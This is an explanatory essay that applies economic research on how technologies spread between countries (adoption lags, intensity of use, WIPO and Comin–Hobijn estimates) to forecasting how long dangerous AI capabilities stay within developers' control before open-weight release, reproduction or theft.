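# What historical technology adoption says about how fast dangerous AI capabilities spread

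## What adoption lags and intensity gaps measure

A handful of companies develop the most capable AI models, so a dangerous ability, such as finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software, will usually appear in their systems first. Anyone who wants to limit the harm needs to estimate how long others will take to obtain the same ability. One possible source for that estimate is the history of earlier technologies. Economists have recorded how steamships, telephones, tractors, computers and mobile networks spread across countries over two centuries, and they express the results in years. Whether those figures can help with an estimate for AI depends first on what they measure.

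Diffusion is the spread of a technology among users, whether or not anyone wants it to spread. Proliferation, a narrower term, is the spread of a dangerous capability to actors whom others want to keep from having it. The question about AI concerns proliferation, but the economists' records are almost entirely about diffusion.

### Starting late and using little

A country can trail the leaders in a technology because it adopted the technology late or because it has used it little since. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its first real use in a given country. Intensity of use is how much a country uses a technology once it has adopted it, relative to the size of its economy or population. The intensity gap is how far a country's intensity of use falls below that of advanced economies.

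Older studies counted the share of potential adopters who had taken a technology up, as Zvi Griliches did in 1957 for hybrid corn in the American Midwest, and fitted an S-shaped curve to it. A count of that kind treats a country with a thousand telephones much like a country with ten million. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper of the World Intellectual Property Organization, follow later work by the economist Diego Comin and co-authors, which uses a curve that separates timing from amount. In simplified form:

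*y* = β₁ + β₂*t* + β₃ ln(*t* − τ − *D*)

Here *y* is the logarithm of what a country produces with the technology in year *t*, τ is the year of invention, *D* is the adoption lag, and β₂*t* is a steady trend. A larger *D* shifts the curve to the right, and a smaller β₁, which reflects lower intensity, shifts it down.

A made-up case shows how data can distinguish a late start from a lower β₁. Suppose a technology invented in 1900 reaches one country in 1910 and another in 1940, that the countries are otherwise identical, and that β₃ equals 1. In 1950 the early country has had the technology for 40 years and the late one for 10, so the late country produces a quarter as much with it. By 1990 they have had it for 80 and 50 years, and the late country produces about 63% as much. The gap caused by a late start shrinks over time, whereas a lower β₁ would keep the ratio between the countries constant.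 The adoption lag in this literature is therefore estimated from the curvature of a country's adoption curve, rather than taken from a record of when the technology first arrived.

A third measure needs no curve at all. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, asked how many years earlier the leading country, for them the United States, had used a technology as intensively as another country uses it now. That number is the usage lag. Vietnam in 1994 had the personal computers per head that the United States had had in 1980, a usage lag of 14 years. (That is how Fink and colleagues describe the case in their text; their chart of it scales computers by GDP, and the choice of denominator can move the answer.)

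Measuring lags in years makes it possible to compare computers with electricity or cars, but the measure has limitations. If a country's use is lower than any level recorded for the United States, the data give only a minimum lag. The lag is negative for countries ahead of the United States, as Comin and colleagues found for 28 of 145 countries in mobile phone use in 2000. The usage lag also combines late arrival with low uptake, so Vietnam's 14 years could reflect either computers that arrived late or computers that arrived early but sold poorly.

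### Closed models, open weights and the oversight window

From here on, a frontier model means one of the most capable AI models existing at a given date, whether or not it is dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety.

Spread depends on who holds the model's weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. People can use a closed model only through access its developer controls, such as a chat application or an interface to which other software sends requests. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides access more finely, into seven levels, and the "closed" end includes services that let customers retrain a model for their own purposes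 without holding the weights.

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor usage, limit how fast anyone uses the model, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, update safeguards, revoke access and discontinue the model. Once somebody downloads the weights, the developer can do none of this for that copy. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but as Bengio and colleagues point out, a motivated person can still find a copy that someone else has stored or re-hosted. The developer also can't repair downloaded copies itself, so it can only publish a corrected version and hope that people install it.

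Developers can therefore open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind the framework, itself develops open-weight models. Once a model is released, there are too many copies to recall in practice. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is downloaded over 3 million times a month from a single hosting site.

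The largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, so someone who downloads one may not be able to make full use of it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the misuse risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

The oversight window is the period in which a capability exists only in systems whose developers can monitor, restrict or withdraw access. It closes when an equivalent exists outside such control, which can happen when a developer releases weights, someone else reproduces the capability and releases it, or someone steals the weights. As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed, according to Bengio and colleagues. If a second closed developer reproduces the capability, the window stays open, but one more company could then release its weights or have them stolen. An open window doesn't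 guarantee safety, since users do find ways around the safeguards of closed models, but developers can still respond.

Two related concepts differ mainly in when the period they measure begins. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes a "critical period" from when leading developers discover a harmful capability to when it reaches malicious or irresponsible actors. Because testing can miss a capability, developers may discover it well after it first exists, so the critical period may be shorter than the oversight window. Helen Toner, a writer on AI policy, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, seen as time to build defences. She observes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a good forecast can lengthen the buffer by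 letting defensive work begin sooner.

Windows of this kind tend to close even if nobody releases or steals anything, because reproducing a given capability gets cheaper. Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on computing power to train it. As chips and algorithms improve, a fixed level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it (the access effect). Training an image classifier to a set accuracy, for example, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. A fixed budget also buys more performance, so the largest investors train better models (the performance effect). A capability then passes from the largest investors to mid-sized companies and eventually to individuals, while those investors stay ahead.

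Toner argues that rules aimed at the frontier can track the few most expensive systems, but rules aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, have to account for that capability becoming cheaper to achieve over time.

### From past lags to a forecast

To estimate the length of the window from history, a forecaster chooses a reference class (the set of past cases to forecast from), finds how long those cases took, and adjusts for how AI differs from them. The result is a window in months or years.

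The estimated adoption lag depends heavily on which class of technologies is considered. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 41 years across all 31 technologies in their data, but only 2 years for fourth-generation mobile networks. Their data include neither nuclear weapons nor leaked hacking tools. These are much smaller classes, but each resembles dangerous AI in a way that tractors don't. Governments tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a leaked tool costs almost nothing to copy.

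The length of an adoption lag depends on the date it is measured from. Fink and colleagues date the electric car to a General Motors prototype of 1973 and the solar panel to a cell made at Bell Labs in 1954, decades before either was a practical purchase for most people. Part of the long lag for such technologies is the time it took to make them good enough that people wanted them. For a dangerous AI capability, the lag starts later in the product's development, when a model already has the capability. A lag measured from the first prototype will overstate the time that remains after that point.

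Applying this record to AI requires adjustments in different directions. AI runs on computers and networks that people already own, which Anthropic (2025) gives as one reason for its fast uptake; electricity, by the same company's comparison, took over 30 years to get from cities to farm households. That argues for a shorter window than the older record suggests. The window could also be longer, because most products in the civilian record had makers eager to sell them, while a frontier developer may sell nothing, or sell access and keep the weights. The record also counts countries, while the actor of concern may be a criminal group of a dozen people. There is no standard way to convert between the two, and I would distrust any forecast that did so without saying so.

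### First follower, typical country, heavy use

Even with the reference class settled, we can measure how long a technology took to spread in at least three ways: the time until the first follower has it, until the typical country has it, or until people use it heavily. These measures differ widely for the telephone, invented in 1876. Fink and colleagues estimate that a country at the fast end of the range (the tenth percentile) adopted it after about 1 year and the median country after 54. They also estimate that developing economies that had adopted it used it at only about 28% of the intensity of advanced ones.

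The oversight window closes when the first follower outside anyone's control acquires the capability, regardless of when the median country does. The typical adopter matters for the later question of how many potential attackers there will be. Heavy use matters most for economic effects and for harms that grow with volume, such as mass fraud.

Writing on AI also blurs these intervals. Anderljung and colleagues list examples of AI models and give a "time to proliferate" for each. They give about seven months for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, because DeepMind had by then built a better one called Gopher. For LLaMA, a model whose weights Meta shared with approved researchers in 2023, they give about a week, because users posted the weights online. DeepMind kept Gopher to itself, while anyone on the internet could get LLaMA, so only the LLaMA figure measures how long a model took to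 reach the public.

### Decades as reassurance, acceleration as warning

People draw opposite lessons from the historical record. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, stress that adoption can take decades. Their main example is electrification. Its productivity gains took nearly 40 years to appear after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise work. They also distinguish availability from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but so infrequently that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours.

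The other reading starts from the trend in adoption lags, which have fallen steeply for newer technologies. According to Anthropic, the internet took around five years to reach the adoption rates that AI reached in two. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that others commonly reproduced or improved on new AI results within one to two years. Some doubt that precedent applies at all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sets out the argument that sufficiently capable systems could solve their own deployment problems and so escape the delays that held back electricity.

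Much of this dispute is about how fast AI will change the economy, that is, about heavy use. Narayanan and Kapoor may well be right that this will take decades, but that would tell us little about the oversight window. Their timeline is reassuring about misuse only if attackers face the same delays as firms, and mostly they do not. A criminal group with a model that finds software flaws does not have to rebuild a factory or satisfy a regulator. The warning also has a weakness, since millions of people can sign up for a closed chatbot without getting access to its weights.

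## How long countries took to adopt 31 technologies

Fink and colleagues inferred their 41-year average lag from the shape of adoption curves, not from records of when each technology arrived. How far a forecast about AI can rely on the figure depends partly on how accurate that inference is.

Their method replaced Griliches's S-shaped curve, which is a logistic function of time:

*Y* = δ₁ / (1 + exp(−δ₂ − δ₃*t*))

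*Y* is the share of potential adopters who have adopted by year *t*, δ₁ is the share at which adoption levels off, δ₂ sets the timing, and δ₃ sets the speed. The curve is a stretched S, steepest when adoption reaches half its final level.

Fitting this curve requires knowing how many potential adopters exist and which of them have adopted. Few countries have records that good, and the count still ignores how much each adopter uses the technology. National totals, such as telephones installed or electricity generated, are easier to find and reflect use as well as adoption. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compiled data on about 115 technologies in over 150 countries and found that the S-shaped logistic pattern disappears when the measure includes intensity of use. Unlike the share of adopters, which can't exceed 100%, the number of telephones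 in a country can keep rising for as long as its economy grows.

### One curve, shifted sideways and vertically

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, built a model around the shape that totals do follow. On a logarithmic scale, telephone lines relative to GDP rise steeply at first and then more and more slowly, and the curves for different countries look like copies of a single curve. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, describe each country's copy as shifted sideways by its adoption lag and vertically by its intensity of use. A draft of the earlier paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), also titled *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, gives the full version of the equation simplified earlier:

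*m* = β₁ + *y* + β₂*t* + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(*t* − τ − *D*) − (1 − α)(*y* − *l*)] + ε

- *m* is the logarithm of the amount of the technology in a country in year *t*. It measures either what the technology produces (tonnes of steel) or the machines that embody it (computers).
- β₁ is a constant for each country and technology. It moves the whole curve up or down and carries the information about intensity.
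- *y* is the logarithm of GDP. Its coefficient is one, so an economy twice as large with the same income per head uses twice as much.
- β₂*t* is a steady trend, shared by all countries, that comes from better quality and cheaper equipment.
- (μ − 1) ln(*t* − τ − *D*) is the bend in the curve. τ is the year of invention and *D* the adoption lag, so the expression inside the logarithm is the number of years since the country adopted.
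- (1 − α)(*y* − *l*) allows for wages. *l* is the logarithm of population, which makes *y* − *l* the logarithm of income per head, and in richer countries the labour that goes with a technology costs more.
- β₃ reflects how strongly demand responds to price, and ε is the error.

Comin and Hobijn take μ (1.3) and α (0.3) from other evidence on American industry. They estimate β₂ and β₃ from US data, which they consider the most reliable, and impose the same values on every other country. This leaves two unknowns, β₁ and *D*, for each technology in each country outside the US. Later versions relax this restriction a little. Comin and Mestieri add France and Britain to the baseline. They also allow for changes from decade to decade that affect advanced and developing economies differently, as do Fink and colleagues.

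The logarithm reflects diminishing gains. The model treats a technology as a series of versions, each a bit better than the last, and a country gains less from one more version the more it already uses. Growth therefore starts fast and slows, and the slowdown depends only on how long ago the country began.

### Getting a date from the bend

The bend adds β₃(μ − 1)/(*t* − τ − *D*) to a technology's growth rate in a given year. The denominator is the number of years since adoption, so the bend adds five times as much to the growth rate ten years after adoption as it does after fifty.

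This is why the method can date an arrival that nobody recorded. Suppose the records for two countries begin in 1950. In one, the growth due to the bend falls by half between 1950 and 1970. The time since adoption must have doubled over those 20 years, from 20 years to 40, so the country adopted in 1930. In the other, that growth falls by only a fifth. This fits a rise in the time since adoption from 80 years to 100, which puts adoption in 1870.

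The second country's date is much less certain. If errors in the records made the fall look like a tenth instead of a fifth, the implied date would move back a century, to 1770. That would be impossible for railways, which Comin and Hobijn date to 1825. After a country has used a technology for 80 years, the curve has little bend left, so small errors in growth produce large errors in the date. Comin and Mestieri therefore point out that the data must cover part of the curved stretch, though they need not reach back to adoption.

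For steam and motor ships, Comin and Hobijn's draft estimates that adoption began in 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria. These are the starting years that best fit each country's whole later path, so they may differ from the year its first steamer entered service. Japan's curve is steeper than Argentina's, which indicates a later start, but it is also higher, because Japan used more ships once it had them. The model fits Japan poorly because it cannot account for the near-total loss of the country's merchant fleet in the Second World War.

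Comin and Hobijn tested the procedure on simulated data for computers, and it recovered the true lags with an average error of about two weeks. But they generated those data from the model itself, so the test shows only that the procedure works if the model is right. Comin and Mestieri ran a more demanding check, estimating a separate bend for each country and testing whether it differed from the common one. In 94% of cases they could not reject a common bend, and the lags estimated with separate bends correlated with the original ones at above 0.9. Noisy data would also make a difference hard to detect, so this check gives the model only moderate support.

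### Averages of 41 to 45 years

Comin and Hobijn published an average adoption time of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Comin and Mestieri get 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. Fink and colleagues also cover 139 countries and add electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile networks, for a total of 31 technologies and an average of 41 years. The similar results show that the average does not depend much on which technologies are included. But the studies do not independently confirm each other, because they all draw on the same historical dataset and use nearly the same equation.

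The table gives some of the estimates by Fink and colleagues. A tenth of countries had lags at or below the "fast" figure, and a tenth had lags at or above the "slow" one.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) | Fast | Slow | Usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | 117 | 35 | 171 | 25 of 34 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 12 | 66 | 60 of 121 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 14 | 6 | 21 | 24 of 27 |
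| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 39 | 65 | 35 of 62 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 11 | 17 | 63 of 64 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 36 | 38 | 21 of 26 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 43 of 45 |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 8 | 4 | 11 | 23 of 110 |
| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 43 of 87 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | −1 | 4 | 32 of 54 |

The negative figure for 4G means that some estimated adoption dates fall before 4G was invented. Fink and colleagues accept dates up to ten years too early as estimation error. Ten years is short compared with the average lag for spindles, but it is five times the average lag for 4G.

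These averages are easy to misread, even for people who know them well. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) write in *Does technology spread faster than ever before?*, a post for a general audience, that steamships took 117 years to achieve global adoption. Their paper gives 117 years for spindles and 119 for ships, and both numbers are averages across countries, not the time until every country had the technology. For ships, the fast figure is 32 years and the slow figure is 180. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report* (2026) defines the lag as the time to a country's first recorded adoption, although the economists estimate it from the later curve.

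The paper's abstract contains a larger discrepancy, putting the lag at 15 years for technologies invented after 2000. The dataset has only two of those, 3G and 4G, with average lags of 7 and 2 years, or about 5 years when pooled across countries. The 15-year figure may have been intended for technologies invented since 1950, whose average lag, calculated from the same table, is between 16 and 17 years. Anyone who used the abstract's figure as the current lag would overstate it about threefold.

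### The technology matters more than the country

Fink and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the 1,275 usable lags could be explained by technology and by country. Technology alone explains about 58% of the variation, country alone about 28%, and the two together 72%. (The text of the paper attributes a further 28% to the overlap between the two, but according to its table the overlap is about 14%, and 28% is the part that neither explains.) Comin and Hobijn's draft, which uses a shorter list of technologies, has a similar split, with 66% for technology and 30% for country.

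For a forecaster, then, the choice of comparison technology matters more than the choice of country. Some of the technology effect comes from date, because newer inventions spread faster. Year of invention alone accounts for 47% of the variation in the logarithm of the lag. But technologies of the same age can also spread at very different speeds. The dataset dates both kidney transplants and solar power to 1954, yet solar power took four times as long to reach the average country. Personal computers and electric cars both start in 1973, with lags of 14 and 37 years. WIPO attributes the slow spread of electric cars to the charging stations and grid capacity they need, and to policy incentives that came late. AI software that runs on existing computers doesn't have to wait for new infrastructure, though training a large model requires chips and electricity on a scale that few countries have.

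The country effect may be somewhat understated. Comin and Hobijn note that poor countries often lack usable data for the oldest and slowest technologies, which makes their average lags look shorter than they were. A country's position can also change. Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan had longer lags than sub-Saharan Africa for many technologies invented before 1950, but these four adopted technologies invented since then about as fast as the rich countries of the OECD. Differences between countries also shrink in absolute terms as lags shorten. Sub-Saharan Africa was 22 years behind the average country in adopting passenger aviation, but only one or two years behind for the newest technologies in the draft, such as the internet. The history of steamships and aircraft therefore supports a government's expectation that less advanced rivals will be decades behind, but the history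 of computers does not.

### Extrapolating to an invention of 2022

Fink and colleagues measure the acceleration by relating the logarithm of the lag to the year of invention. Across the full sample they find:

ln(lag) = 4.350 − 0.0111 × (year − 1820)

Each later year of invention shortens the expected lag by about 1.1%, so the lag halves roughly every 62 years. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in 2022, which is 202 years after 1820. The right-hand side comes to 2.11, and the predicted lag is about 8 years. A regression on technologies invented after 1990 has a much steeper slope:

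ln(lag) = 11.96 − 0.0570 × (year − 1820)

In this regression, the lag halves about every 12 years. For 2022, the right-hand side comes to 0.45, which gives a predicted lag of about 1.6 years. Two regressions from the same paper therefore give predictions that differ by a factor of five. According to WIPO, ChatGPT actually had users in virtually every country within days.

"Within days" and "8 years" measure somewhat different things. The first is the time until somebody in a country opened the website, while the second is a regression's prediction of the kind of lag estimated from decades of use. WIPO leaves generative AI out of its lag estimates because the long-run data don't exist yet. The lag also depends on the starting date, and would be about two years if the invention were dated to GPT-3 in 2020. Even so, it is hard to find an interpretation under which 8 years is right.

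Long-run trends would have overestimated how long countries took to adopt mobile networks. Fink and colleagues also fit a line only to technologies invented before 1990. Extended forward, that line predicts lags of about 15 years for 2G, 13 for 3G and 12 for 4G, while the estimated averages are 8, 7 and 2. The predicted lags are too long by a factor of about two for 2G and 3G, and six for 4G.

That favors the post-1990 regression, but its 90 observations cover only three technologies, 2G, 3G and 4G, and most of the fall in lag comes from 4G. The average lag fell only from 8 years for 2G to 7 for 3G, which was invented a decade later. That is about 1.3% a year, close to the two-century trend, and continuing at that pace from 3G would give a lag of about 5 years for 2022. The three are also successive generations of one product, so operators already had masts and paying customers when 4G arrived.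 And the data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone that can use it. The 2-year lag for 4G therefore measures availability, while the 39-year lag for cars is based on the number of vehicles in use.

Other research suggests that the acceleration is real. WIPO summarises work by Van den Bulte (2000) on 31 electrical household goods introduced in the United States between 1923 and 1996. In mid-century, a new product could take more than a decade to go from limited use to near saturation, and by the 1980s that time had roughly halved. This evidence covers spread among households within one country, not between countries, but it doesn't depend on the diffusion-curve model or on mobile networks.

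The long-run regressions give even odder results when split by income group. The fit is 3.673 − 0.00678 × (year − 1820) for advanced economies and 4.538 − 0.0122 × (year − 1820) for developing ones. For 2022, they predict lags of about 10 years for advanced economies and about 8 for developing ones. This would mean the average poor country now gets new technologies two years before the average rich one, which contradicts WIPO's own finding that advanced economies have consistently adopted early.

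The order reverses because developing economies started with far longer lags (94 years against 39 for an invention of 1820, on these fits) and their lags have fallen faster, so the two straight lines cross at about 1980. Comin and Mestieri's older regressions, on 25 technologies, still give Western countries the shorter lag in 2022, at about 8 years against 9 for the rest. The post-1990 fits also give advanced economies the shorter lag, at about 1 year against 1.7, but the figure for advanced economies is based on only 12 observations. The reversal has no support as a finding about rich and poor countries, and is best read as a warning about extending the lines this far.

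All these regressions are also biased because they leave out the quickest adopters, which matters for fast-spreading technologies. They use the logarithm of the adoption lag, which is undefined for lags of zero or less, so they drop 38 of the 1,275 usable estimates, including 8 of the 98 for mobile networks.

### Discarded estimates, starting dates and missing failures

Fink and colleagues attempted 2,233 estimates, one for each available pair of country and technology, and discarded 958 (43%). They rejected an estimate as implausible if it put adoption more than ten years before invention, and as imprecise if it was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Comin and Hobijn, who discarded about a third of their estimates, give three causes for unusable results. Some records are too noisy to show the curve's bend, and some start long after adoption, when the curve is nearly straight.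 In others, growth speeds up instead of slowing, as happened in some African countries after decolonisation or civil war.

The share of estimates lost varies widely by technology: 1 of 64 for personal computers, 90 of 139 for telephones, 97 of 117 for fertiliser and 87 of 110 for 2G networks. 2G probably lost so many because it launched in 1991 but its coverage records begin in 2000, when many countries had already passed the informative part of the adoption curve. The significance test may also bias the results. If it checks whether a lag differs from zero, as the wording suggests, a true lag of one year is more likely to fail than a true lag of fifty years with the same margin of error. The remaining estimates would then overstate the average lag, particularly for recent technologies.

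The published percentiles point to another problem, which the paper does not discuss. For tractors, the median, ninetieth percentile and ninety-ninth percentile lags are all 69 years. That would mean about half of the 86 countries adopted the tractor in 1961, 69 years after its invention in 1892. For fertiliser, the same three percentiles are all 51 years, and 51 years after 1910 is also 1961. Many countries' farm records probably start in about 1961, which would explain the shared date better than coincidence. The logarithm in the equation is undefined until after the adoption date, so the model can't place adoption later than a country's first observation, and these estimates seem to be sitting at that limit. Many of those countries probably had tractors earlier, in which case their true lags are shorter.

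Newer technologies may have the same problem. The lags imply average adoption dates of 1999 for 2G, 2008 for 3G and 2011 for 4G, close to the years when their coverage records begin (2000, 2007 and 2012). For electric cars, the implied date and the first year of data are both 2010. The post-1990 regression could therefore partly reflect when statisticians began to keep records. The match doesn't show that the estimates are wrong, because these technologies did spread in those years.

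Researchers also have to choose the invention dates, and they have done so inconsistently. They date cellphones from the first call on a portable handset, in 1973, and electric cars from a prototype shown the same year. They date each of the three mobile network generations from a commercial launch, in Finland, Japan and Norway respectively. Lags for the older devices therefore include years of development that the lags for networks leave out, and some of the apparent acceleration comes from this difference in dating. Dating the electric car from 2010 would cut its average lag from 37 years to about zero. For AI, the lags counted from a launch are the better guide, because the count starts with a model that already has the capability.

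The choice of technologies biases the average lag in the opposite direction. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, include only major technologies that rich and poor countries alike have widely adopted. This excludes inventions that flopped and inventions that a few countries kept to themselves. The lags for these technologies have not ended yet, so leaving them out shortens the average. Comin and Mestieri assume that their sample represents all technologies invented in the period. That may be reasonable for explaining national incomes, but it is a poor assumption for a capability that its developers intend to withhold, because the sample excludes technologies that were successfully withheld.

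## How intensively countries use what they adopt

As adoption lags shortened, the difference in lags between rich and poor countries almost disappeared. Comin and Mestieri compare 17 Western countries, including Japan, with the rest of their sample. According to their fitted trends, the other countries adopted a technology invented in 1820 about 42 years later than the Western countries did, but one invented in 1983 only about 3 years later.

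Poorer countries got newer technologies sooner but fell further behind in how much they used them. The same trends put intensity of use outside the West at about 55% of the Western level for an invention of 1820 and about 24% for one of 1983. If AI follows this pattern, its early arrival in a country will be a poor guide to how much most people there use it.

### From a vertical shift to a percentage

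Comin and Mestieri convert β₁, the constant that sets the height of a country's curve, into an intensity figure, *I*, as follows:

ln *I* = (β₁ − β₁ᵂ)/β₃ + (γ/2)(*D* − *D*ᵂ)

The superscript W marks the Western average. Subtracting that average removes the units, so spindles and kilowatt-hours become comparable. Dividing by β₃ removes the effect of how strongly demand responds to price. The last term corrects for late adoption. A late adopter works with older versions of the technology, which lowers its β₁, so without the correction the delay would count against it twice. The paper sets γ, the yearly productivity growth within a technology, at 0.7%. For a country that adopted 40 years after the West, the correction is 0.0035 × 40 = 0.14, which raises its intensity by about 15%.

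Their average for ln *I* is −0.76, which puts intensity at 47% of the West's (exp(−0.76)). Dividing by β₃ makes this gap look much smaller than the gap in telephones per dollar of GDP. At their preferred values, β₃ is about 4.6 for technologies measured by output, so a country with the West's income, wages and adoption date but 47% of its intensity would produce only about 3% as much with the technology (0.47 to the power 4.6). Observed ratios will differ from this because real countries also differ in income and wages. The percentage is closer to a productivity measure than to a count of machines, so it is useful for ranking technologies and following trends but is a poor guide to how many telephones a country has.

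The method also assumes that use rises in proportion to GDP. When Comin and Mestieri estimate that relationship from American, British and French history, they find that a 1% rise in income goes with a 1.6% to 2% rise in use. If so, some of the low intensity in the main estimates is an effect of low income. The divergence remains after accounting for this, with relative intensity outside the West falling by 0.44% for each year later that a technology was invented, compared with 0.50% in the main estimates.

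### What each margin did to incomes

Average income in the West was about twice the level elsewhere in 1820 and about seven times in 2000. To see how much of this widening these two trends could explain, Comin and Mestieri modeled two economies, one Western and one non-Western, each with its estimated lags and intensities. In the model, growth at the technological frontier jumps from 0.2% to 2% a year in 1765, the year they associate with James Watt's steam engine.

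Before the jump, lags hardly matter. A 42.5-year lag behind a frontier that grows at 0.2% a year puts the West ahead by only 9%, while the initial difference in intensity puts it ahead by a factor of about 2.4. Once the frontier grows at 2% a year, the same lag eventually puts the West ahead by a factor of 2.3. A delay of fixed length leaves followers further behind when the leaders are improving quickly, which matters when AI developers describe a rival as "only" some months behind.

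The simulations then switch the two trends on and off:

| Simulation | Growth in the income ratio between the West and the rest, 1820–2000 |
|---|---|
| Lags and intensity both follow their estimated trends | 2.95-fold |
| Lags shorten, intensity stays at its initial level | almost none |
| Intensity diverges, lags stay at their initial level | 3.5-fold |
| Neither changes, only the frontier speeds up | 2.1-fold |
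| Historical data | 3.9-fold |

Differences in adoption lags and in intensity of use both contributed to income divergence in the nineteenth century. By 1900 the simulated income ratio has grown by 32%, or by 16% if intensity stays fixed. In the twentieth century, shorter lags narrowed income differences, but the divergence in intensity more than offset this.

The full simulation reproduces about three quarters of the historical divergence, and other reasonable assumptions give increases between 2.5-fold and 3.3-fold. This is an accounting result, because the intensity parameter combines the effects of everything that makes a country use a technology less than its income and adoption date would predict. Comin and Mestieri say they do not try to explain why use diverged.

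### Intensity by technology

Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise with their 31 technologies. Their average for ln *I* is −0.62, and they report that developing economies use technologies 53% as intensively as advanced ones. This ratio varies widely across technologies.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average ln *I* | Intensity relative to advanced economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotton spindles | 1779 | −0.15 | 86% |
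| Rail freight | 1825 | −0.30 | 74% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | −0.33 | 72% |
| Telephone | 1876 | −1.26 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | −0.77 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | −1.43 | 24% |
| Harvesters | 1912 | −1.53 | 22% |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | −0.27 | 76% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | −0.70 | 50% |
| Cellphones | 1973 | −0.84 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | −0.83 | 44% |
| 2G mobile networks | 1991 | 0.10 | 110% |
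| 3G mobile networks | 2001 | −0.02 | 98% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 0.30 | 135% |

The 53% figure is too high for developing economies because it averages all 1,275 usable estimates, including 347 from advanced economies, whose average is zero by construction. Excluding those lowers the mean to about −0.85, or 43%, close to the 44% from one of the paper's own regressions. The same correction lowers Comin and Mestieri's 47% to about 36%. The figures for single technologies seem to have the same problem, so most of the gaps in the table are probably wider than shown.

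Countries also differ widely from the average. For the internet, a tenth of countries have an intensity of 13% or less, and another tenth have 109% or more.

For inventions before 1990, Fink and colleagues find that relative intensity in developing economies falls by 0.29% for each later year of invention, a slower divergence than Comin and Mestieri found. The year of invention explains only about 3% of the variation, and the table doesn't show much of a steady decline. Intensity drops sharply between the telegraph and the telephone, then recovers for some later technologies but not others. The gaps seem widest for things that millions of households or farms have to buy, such as cars, telephones and harvesters, and narrower where a few organisations do the work for everyone, as with railways and transplant surgery. Oxygen steelmaking, at 36%, is a clear exception. If this pattern is real,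 low national intensity is weak reassurance about any capability that a single organisation can operate.

### Mobile networks and the claimed reversal

The last three rows of the table would overturn the historical pattern. Fink and colleagues call them compelling evidence of leapfrogging, in which countries skip landlines and go straight to mobile. In a post for general readers, *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?*, Menéndez, Fink and Raffo (2026) write that developing countries "use mobile technologies more intensively than their advanced counterparts".

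The data can't support that sentence because, like the lags for these networks, they measure coverage rather than use. Also, once a network reaches everyone in the rich countries, their coverage can't rise any further, so the gap closes as other countries build masts, regardless of how much people use the network.

The equation also relates the number of people covered to GDP. If networks reach everyone in two countries with equal populations, the poorer country has more covered people per dollar of output. The equation's adjustment for wages has the opposite effect, so it is hard to tell how much this matters for the 135%.

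Cellphones are a better test because they are what people use on these networks. Their intensity is 43%, but that figure appears to come from a dataset that Comin and Hobijn released in 2009, so it excludes the years since, when phones became far more common in poor countries.

More recent surveys show that use still lags far behind coverage. GSMA (2025), the trade body for mobile operators, reported that 96% of the world's population lived within range of mobile internet but only 58% used it on their own device. News Central's *Just 9% of Africans Lack Internet Coverage* gives the trade body's 2026 figures for Africa, where 9% of people have no coverage and 63% have coverage but don't use it, which leaves 28% who do. WIPO's chapter *Connect, adopt, absorb* counts internet use of any kind and puts the share of people online in 2025 at 36% in Africa and 92% in Europe.

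People who are online also differ in how much they use the internet. A typical user in a high-income country generates nearly eight times as much mobile data as one in a low-income country, according to estimates from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecoms, reported by IT-Online. Data volume is an imperfect measure of use, because a money transfer by text message uses almost no data but may matter more to its sender than an evening of video.

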